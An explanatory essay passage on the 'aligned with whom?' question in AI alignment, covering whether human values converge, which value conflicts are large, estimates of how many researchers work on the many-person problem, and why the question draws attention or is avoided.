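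Whether everyone's rankings fit on one line matters for voting. In the Condorcet cycle, Ana ranked the options P, Q, R; Ben ranked them Q, R, P; and Chloe ranked them R, P, Q. No line fits all three rankings, because nobody ranks the middle option on a line last, and here each option is someone's last choice. Suppose Chloe changes her ranking to R, Q, P after a discussion. Their favourites still differ, but Q now beats both P and R by two votes to one, so the cycle is gone.

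None of these studies can show what people would want after the kind of reflection that CEV assumes. The participants talked for hours or days and kept the same memories, loyalties and intelligence. Their views might keep converging if they had a thousand years, or might stop converging after the first week. Separate groups could also reach different conclusions. The organisers choose the briefings, the experts and the order of discussion, which could influence what people conclude, just as the altruist's values depended on when she read a certain novel.

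### When small differences become large

Even if reflection left everyone with nearly the same values, the remaining differences could still matter if Yudkowsky is right that value is fragile. Carlsmith points out that if your neighbour controlled a superintelligence, their slightly different values could then ruin the future as surely as an AI's.

Two different goals can lead to the same actions in ordinary life because people's options are limited. A superintelligence can search a far larger range of options, and the best one for one goal may be terrible for the other. Carlsmith borrows a comparison from the blogger Scott Alexander, in which several train lines share a stretch of track before splitting and ending in different towns. Which train you take doesn't matter until the lines split. Similarly, utilitarians and religious believers agree that stealing from the poor is wrong, but the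 universe that one would build with unlimited power might appal the other.

The resources available also affect how much people disagree, even when their values stay the same. Suppose Ana and Ben both want to spend the first 10 units keeping everyone healthy and comfortable. Ana wants to spend anything left over on creating bliss, and Ben wants to spend it on wilderness. If there are only 10 units, an AI serving either of them will do the same thing. If there are 20, they disagree about half of the spending, and if there are 1,000, about 99% of it.

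A common argument is that people's values might converge if they thought for long enough, because humans have similar bodies, brains and upbringings. Carlsmith calls this "a strong, convenient, and thus-far-undefended empirical hypothesis". Classical and negative utilitarians, for example, often think in similar ways and read the same blogs, but their ideals are very different. Classical utilitarians want as much happiness and as little suffering as possible, so their ideal universe is full of bliss. Negative utilitarians care only about reducing suffering, so they may prefer an empty universe.

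Similarity between people's values could still help a great deal if it holds at the extremes. Suppose Ana and Ben score every possible future, their scores follow bell curves, and the correlation between them is 0.9. If Ana scores a future five standard deviations above her average, Ben would be expected to score it 4.5 above his, so he would have little reason to object. The fragility argument works only if the correlation breaks down among extreme futures, and Carlsmith says its supporters have to explain much better when and why that happens.

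Plentiful resources might make the differences easier to live with. With 1,000 units, Ana and Ben can make everyone comfortable and still have 495 each, Ana for bliss and Ben for wilderness. If Ben stops caring about wilderness after 100 units, he can have everything he wants and leave Ana with 890. Many people's wishes may similarly take few resources to satisfy, as in Forethought's division of the galaxies.

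Carlsmith thinks this is another convenient assumption. If goals that take few resources to satisfy would make humans safe for one another, he asks, why couldn't developers give an AI such goals too? Even with abundance, two people can't both have the highest status in town, and someone who wants abortion banned everywhere still won't be satisfied.

The argument depends heavily on one agent taking control of everything. People have never had identical values, and they live together partly because laws, rivals and elections stop any of them from remaking the world. A commenter on Carlsmith's essay points out that population growth constantly adds people with different values, yet this doesn't seem bad for those already here. That is a good reason not to fear difference in itself, but it is less reassuring about a superintelligence, because new people don't gain control of everything. Carlsmith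 nevertheless expects that a great many humans would use such power far better than an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips.

### Which conflicts are large

Conflicts over style are small, however often they appear in the data, because an AI can give one user a 53-word answer about necklaces and another a 356-word answer. People also disagree little about preventing the worst outcomes. Apart from the few who want others to suffer, nearly everyone wants protection from murder, disease and extinction. An AI that only had to stop a catastrophe, like the AI in Soares's plan, could rely largely on this agreement.

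Disagreements over how to weigh shared values are moderate. Most people would save the young before the old, and most would consider the same facts when choosing between two kidney patients, but they would differ on how much weight to give age or each fact. A compromise will often be close enough to most people's views for them to accept it, though all the harm falls on the patient who doesn't get the kidney.

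People now compete fiercely for money, jobs and land, and this competition might become much milder if AI made everyone rich. Whether it does depends on how people share the wealth, and they would still compete for power and status.

The largest present conflicts are over how other people should live. Neither wealth nor giving people separate AIs removes these conflicts, though discussion helps with some. Survey evidence suggests that countries have moved further apart on several of them. The conflict over what to do with the distant future could be even larger, but nobody can measure it yet because few people have had any reason to decide what they would want.

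## How much attention the question gets, and why

Conflicts over how other people should live are large and persistent, so one might expect a lot of research on how an AI should handle them. People disagree about whether there is too much of this research or far too little. In *Aligned to whom?*, Yudkowsky and Soares warn that debating whose values a superintelligence should follow could derail efforts to stop anyone from building one. Dale and Saad wrote in May 2024 that the normative side of alignment had received relatively little attention, while technical research was growing rapidly. Cederborg and Chi went further, saying that no research project was devoted to analysing alignment targets.

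These claims conflict less than they seem to, because they are about different people. Yudkowsky and Soares describe the public and political debate, Dale and Saad describe research, and Cederborg and Chi describe one specialised kind of research. None of them gives a count to support the claim.

### How much would be too much

Attention can be disproportionate to a problem's difficulty, its urgency or the number of people already working on it. Miller guesses that aligning AI with one person's values is less than a fifth of the whole problem, which implies that most of the effort should go to aligning it with many people's values. Yudkowsky and Soares think that almost no effort should go to that at present.

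Yudkowsky's 2004 paper was less dismissive. He ranked choosing "something nice to do with the AI" midway in theoretical difficulty between two technical problems, and called it a life-or-death problem, though not the most important one. He wrote that a project can fail as easily at this last step as at the first, but that few get far enough to fail there. He compared AI projects to revolutions, saying that most never happen and that most of those that succeed go wrong because the new rulers aren't nice.

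People who are pessimistic about learning to steer a powerful AI would divide the research effort differently from optimists. Suppose a good future requires someone to learn to steer such an AI and then to give it a good target. A pessimist might put the chance of learning to steer at 10% and the chance of a good target at 50%, which makes the overall chance 5%. Raising the chance of a good target by ten percentage points would bring the total to 6%, while raising the chance of steering by ten points would bring it to 10%. An optimist who puts the chance of steering at 80% would start from an overall chance of 40%. Ten more points for a good target would bring that to 48%, while ten more for steering would bring it to 45%. Two people could therefore agree on how many researchers study alignment targets and still disagree about whether there are too many.

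Cederborg and Chi's case rests partly on how few people work on the topic. When almost nobody does, one more person may quickly find something important, as Cederborg did with the parliamentary version of CEV. That is a reason to add a few researchers even if the topic deserves only a small share of the total.

### Counting researchers

The most useful count comes from Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), which estimates how many full-time staff work on each topic:

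| Topic | Estimated full-time staff |
|---|---:|
| "Aligned to who?" (respecting many values and cultures) | 5–15 |
| Aligning AI to a social contract | 5–10 |
| Aligning AI to its role and context | 5 |
| Corrigibility (two entries added together) | 2–20 |
| Removing dangerous knowledge from models | 10–50 |
| Iterative alignment (adjusting models by training on their output) | More than 500 |

The first three topics are the closest to the many-person problem. About 15 to 30 people work on them, perhaps fewer, because some researchers, such as Tan Zhi-Xuan, appear under more than one. That is 3% to 6% of the number doing iterative alignment, but about as many as work on corrigibility. Someone who thinks corrigibility is far more urgent could therefore argue that the many-person problem gets too much attention, while someone comparing it with iterative alignment could argue that it gets too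 little.

The figures are rough. Arb Research spent only about two hours on each entry, left out most work on policy and strategy, and says that it mostly captured problems people can already write papers about. The figures also depend heavily on how the review categorises work. The review lists the study by Gölz and colleagues of how much welfare a voting rule can lose as a criticism of iterative alignment, not under "Aligned to who?". *Aligned to who?*, the Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's web page for that topic, includes an index of how much power different organisations have over AI, which is a different subject from how to combine people's values.

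The 500 people doing iterative alignment are even harder to classify. Many of them train models on the pooled judgements of many raters, so their work combines people's preferences. The many-person problem is one of the best-staffed topics in the field if they count as working on it, but one of the smaller ones if only people who study *how* to combine preferences count.

Counting research agendas instead of staff doesn't help much. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Orthodox Problems* (2025) links 24 agendas to the problem that human values are fragile and hard to specify, and only six to corrigibility. But one person's values are hard to specify too, so the 24 include work on aligning AI with one person as well as with many. The size of the whole field is also uncertain. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (2025) counted organisations and staff, but a reader replied that it had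 missed dozens of organisations.

*Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025) started with 172 academic papers and analysed 85 in full. It found mostly new methods and proposals for how to think about the subject. Its categories don't separate work on one person's values from work on many people's either.

There are some signs of academic interest. *Human-AI Alignment* (Shen, Gordon and colleagues, 2025), a tutorial at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, gave "pluralistic and collective alignment" 35 of its 120 minutes of talks, as much as evaluation and oversight. One tutorial is a small sample, and its organisers may have given the subject that much time because they had a speaker who knew it.

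Experts' opinions of the topic are also hard to measure. *Expert Survey* (2025) asked specialists to rate areas of AI safety research from 1 to 5 for importance and for tractability, then multiplied the two averages. Pluralistic value alignment scored 4 × 4 = 16 and came 19th, but only four people rated it. If one had rated its importance a point lower, it would have scored 3.75 × 4 = 15, close to the 14.88 of a topic that came 30th.

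No available count shows that researchers give the many-person problem too much attention. The staffing estimates somewhat support Dale and Saad's view, at least for people who study the problem directly.

### What researchers and the public worry about

Surveys can show whether the question is on people's minds, even if few of them work on it. O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, surveyed more than 4,000 people who had recently written AI papers. In June and July 2024 they asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?", and sorted 3,718 written answers into categories. These are some of them:

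| Worry | Share of answers |
|---|---:|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Loss of jobs | 7.1% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Concentration of power | 3.9% |
| Inequality | 3.8% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |
| Development for profit | 3.2% |
| Lack of public participation | 0.1% |

Researchers mentioned power and inequality about as often as alignment and existential risk. But only a handful named the public's lack of involvement in governing AI, which is the category closest to the many-person problem. So the survey gives no sign that AI researchers in general are preoccupied with whose values AI should follow. (About 8% of the people invited took part, and most of those worked in universities, so safety teams at companies may think differently.)

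The British public didn't seem preoccupied with it either. O'Donovan and colleagues compared their results with a 2023 survey by the UK's Office for National Statistics, in which people chose from a list of possible harms. The top three were disinformation, the use of data without consent, and cybercrime, followed by worse customer service. But people could pick only what was on the list, so this is weak evidence about what they would ask if someone explained superintelligence to them.

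Newcomers to AI safety may well ask "aligned with whom?" almost at once. Nobody seems to have counted how often this happens, but Carlsmith writes as though researchers have heard the question many times. Hearing it so often could lead them to overestimate how much attention it gets. If 1,000 newcomers each spend a minute on the question before moving on, they spend less than 17 hours on it in total, but a researcher who answers all of them will feel that it comes up constantly.

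### Easy to argue about

In 1957 the historian C. Northcote Parkinson joked about a committee that approves a nuclear reactor within minutes and then argues at length about a bicycle shed, because few of its members understand reactors but all of them can picture a shed. This pattern became known as Parkinson's law of triviality.

Yudkowsky made the same complaint about AI in 2004, writing that "all attention tends to focus on that which is easiest to argue about." Explaining why you want to fly to London is much easier than explaining how a Boeing 747 works. Similarly, anyone can say what a superintelligence should do, but few people can discuss how to keep its goals stable while it rewrites its own code.

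If this explanation is right, people with little technical knowledge should raise the question most often, and they should prefer the parts of it that need no mathematics. There is no good data on the first prediction, but the history of CEV offers some support for the second. Yudkowsky expected people to argue about whether humanity's extrapolated volition would favour Democrats or Republicans. Yet for years nobody noticed the flaw in the parliamentary version, even though a one-line calculation shows it. A topic can evidently attract a lot of talk and very little careful work, which would help explain why Yudkowsky and Cederborg describe this question's popularity so differently.

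Choosing an AI's target isn't trivial, so the comparison with the bicycle shed is unfair in one respect. Non-experts also have more to contribute to that choice than to the design of a reactor. For example, an engineer who can build the household robot still knows less than the grandparent about how much a quiet evening is worth.

### The poisoned banana

The question may attract attention because it is about who gets power. Some AI safety researchers find this exasperating. Carlsmith imagines how Yudkowsky's circle would respond to someone who asks "aligned with whom?": they have just explained that everyone is about to be killed, and the listener's mind has gone to "monkey politics". The listener is like a monkey fighting over a "poisoned banana". (The wording is Carlsmith's paraphrase of their attitude, not a quotation from Yudkowsky.)

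Carlsmith partly agrees with them. He compares the situation to *Game of Thrones*, the television series in which Queen Cersei stays behind to protect her throne instead of helping to fight an invading army of the dead. If everyone really is about to die, people should put aside their quarrels. But he points out that comparing AIs to the army of the dead assumes much of what the economist Robin Hanson disputes. Hanson accuses people who worry about AI of treating it as an alien enemy and wanting too much control over the values that shape the future. Carlsmith also thinks the question is useful because arguments about why an AI would be dangerous often apply to humans too, and researchers can test them against people's long history of trying to live with others who have different values.

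In an online discussion about alignment, one participant claimed that people who ask "aligned to whom?" are usually confused, and would rather work on the technical problem if they understood the situation. Another replied with a version of the monkey story in which the banana is radioactive and will irradiate the whole tribe, whichever monkey brings it home. The second participant agreed that many people need to hear this, but said that alignment researchers are trying to find a banana that is safe to eat, and once they succeed, it matters very much which monkey gets it. If researchers keep dismissing this concern, the participant added, the people who raise it will feel unheard and stop listening to the technical argument as well.

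The first participant called this a fair response but still doubted that an AI aligned with the people now likely to build one would be extremely bad. The response seems right. People who ask who will control a superintelligence correctly understand that a controllable one would be dangerous in the wrong hands. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, the only mistake these people make is to assume that anyone could control it.

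If people ask the question because they are confused, they should lose interest once someone explains the technical problem, but if they are concerned about power and fear being shut out, they should come back to it. Nobody seems to have tested this, but some experts share the concern about power. Most of the AI researchers in the survey by O'Donovan and colleagues thought the technology industry had too big a role in setting research priorities, and a large majority worried that some people would benefit from AI more than others.

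But fear of concentrated power doesn't explain every kind of interest in the many-person problem. Someone who distrusts AI companies will probably want laws that restrain them, and may not care whether a reward model uses Borda count.

### Governments with opinions about AI's values

In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", that required US agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. The order singled out "diversity, equity, and inclusion" as an ideology that can distort a model's answers. China's rules for generative AI, in force since August 2023, require services to uphold "core socialist values".

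If political disputes like these cause the attention, interest should rise after such events and concentrate on subjects that divide political parties, such as race and gender. People should also ask which side a model is on more often than how it could serve both. Much newspaper coverage probably fits this pattern, but nobody seems to have tracked whether interest in the underlying question rose after the order.

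Governments can give companies a commercial reason to care, since a company that wants federal contracts has to decide what neutrality means. Researchers have taken up that problem too. *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible—But Here Is How to Approximate It* is one of the nine works on the Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety page for "Aligned to who?" But recent politics can't explain why people were already arguing about CEV in 2004.

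### Theorems ready to use

Academics had studied voting and bargaining for decades before anyone trained a chatbot. A researcher who notices that a reward model combines many people's choices can immediately apply Arrow's theorem or the Borda count to it, and may get a publishable result. Researchers have no comparable set of theorems about making a superintelligence care about what its developers intended.

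This would lead us to expect many papers on the parts of the problem that fit existing mathematics and few on the rest, which is roughly what has happened. Since 2023 researchers have proved results about Borda count, near-copies of answers, unanimous preferences and lost welfare. They have written much less about who should get a vote, though Bachmann and colleagues are an exception.

Impossibility results are especially convenient because a single proof can rule out a whole class of rules. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) cites one, similar to Arrow's, about choosing alignment targets through democratic representation. It also cites another paper by the same authors, which argues that no single system can be fairly aligned with many stakeholders. It presents pluralistic alignment as a way out, because different people can then set different targets. As with Arrow's theorem,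 how much such a result matters depends on whether an AI needs to meet all the conditions in the proof.

The availability of theorems explains which parts of the problem academics choose better than it explains how much work they do overall. Work chosen this way can still be valuable, as when the result about near-copies revealed a weakness in a method that companies use. But the availability of theorems is a reason not to judge a problem's importance by the number of papers about it, and that measure may become less reliable. Halpern and colleagues disclose that AI models contributed to the conceptual development and writing of their paper, and if AI makes theorems easier to produce, the topics with the most convenient mathematics will gain the most papers.

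### Disagreement in the data

Developers also run into the many-person problem without looking for it. To choose influential papers for their study, Smart and colleagues started with four that each had more than 1,000 citations:

- *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017)
- *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021)
- *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022)
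- *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022)

All four deal with learning from human preferences. The last, by Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI, includes a section called "Who are we aligning to?". The company had hired about 40 contractors to write and rate answers, and they agreed with one another about 73% of the time. A team that uses such ratings has to decide how to handle the disagreements in its own data, even if no philosopher or politician raises the question.

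If this experience draws attention to the question, developers would probably discuss it mostly in connection with data and pay for better data. Some have paid for better data. The five-country survey by Zhang, Milli and colleagues produced a collection of preferences that developers can use to train models on more varied values.

But people who see disagreement every day can also learn to ignore it. Developers who treat it as noise face the problem of differing values thousands of times a day and handle it with a default that nobody debated.

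### The missing word in "alignment"

The word "alignment" leads people to ask whose values an AI should be aligned with, because it makes little sense to call something aligned without saying what it is aligned with. The word "control" raises the question less, since most listeners will assume that a machine's builders are the ones trying to control it.

Even careful researchers find it hard to separate the two meanings. O’Donovan and colleagues put "alignment and control" into one category. Their example is a researcher who worried about relying on AI for high-stakes decisions without knowing whether it is aligned with "our interests". The researcher may have feared that AI will escape everyone's control, or that it will serve somebody else's interests. Separate survey questions about each fear would be more informative.

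If the word "alignment" is an important cause, people should ask "with whom?" more often after hearing about "the alignment problem" than after hearing the same danger described as losing control of AI. This would be easy to test, but nobody seems to have done it. History suggests that the word isn't the whole explanation, because Yudkowsky was writing about "Friendly AI" in 2004 and already expected people to argue about what it should do. But "friendly" also leaves out whom the AI should be friendly to, so it may have raised the same question.

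### Why safety researchers avoid it

Some people in the AI safety field have also tried to discourage discussion of the question. Yudkowsky, for example, charged a fee for arguing about CEV's output on one mailing list. Besides the $10 and $1,000 options, members could pay $50 for a month or $200 for a year, and past donations counted. He explained that CEV was easier to speculate about than his earlier, vaguer ideas, and he feared that people would enjoy speculating so much that they would never do anything useful.

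Members could still discuss technical questions and point out flaws for free, so the rule did not ban the many-person problem, and Cederborg's analysis would have cost nothing. But Yudkowsky warned that he would bill anyone who disguised speculation by adding "which could be a problem if". He called the policy an experiment and may have meant it partly as a joke. The policy is better evidence of what one influential researcher wanted to discourage than of how people behaved afterwards.

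The exchange that Miller started on the Effective Altruism Forum suggests that a similar attitude lasted. One participant compared the belief that aligning AI with anyone is the hard part to the basic picture of genetics, in which DNA makes RNA and RNA makes protein. On this view, both are shared premises that let researchers get on with their work without constantly reopening the question. Another participant agreed that the premise helps alignment researchers concentrate on their mission instead of fighting one another, which gives them a reason to promote it whether or not it is true. But this participant insisted that most of them would believe it anyway.

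A third participant described the phrase "human values" as mostly diplomatic, since researchers are talking to other humans, many of whom would object if an AI left some people out. The participant thought researchers would say "humans and animals" if enough of their audience cared about animals. By using the phrase, researchers reassure everyone that they are included without having to say what will happen when those people disagree.

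These admissions help explain why few safety researchers study the question even though outsiders constantly raise it. They don't show that the researchers are wrong, and a small field has good reasons to avoid quarrels about abortion or religion. But avoiding the topic also has risks. Miller feared that companies would treat alignment as solved once it worked in a narrow technical sense, and would then push ahead at full speed. Avoidance may also keep the question coming back, because a newcomer who asks "aligned with whom?" and hears only about a poisoned banana learns nothing about how an AI might handle disagreement and will probably ask somebody else.
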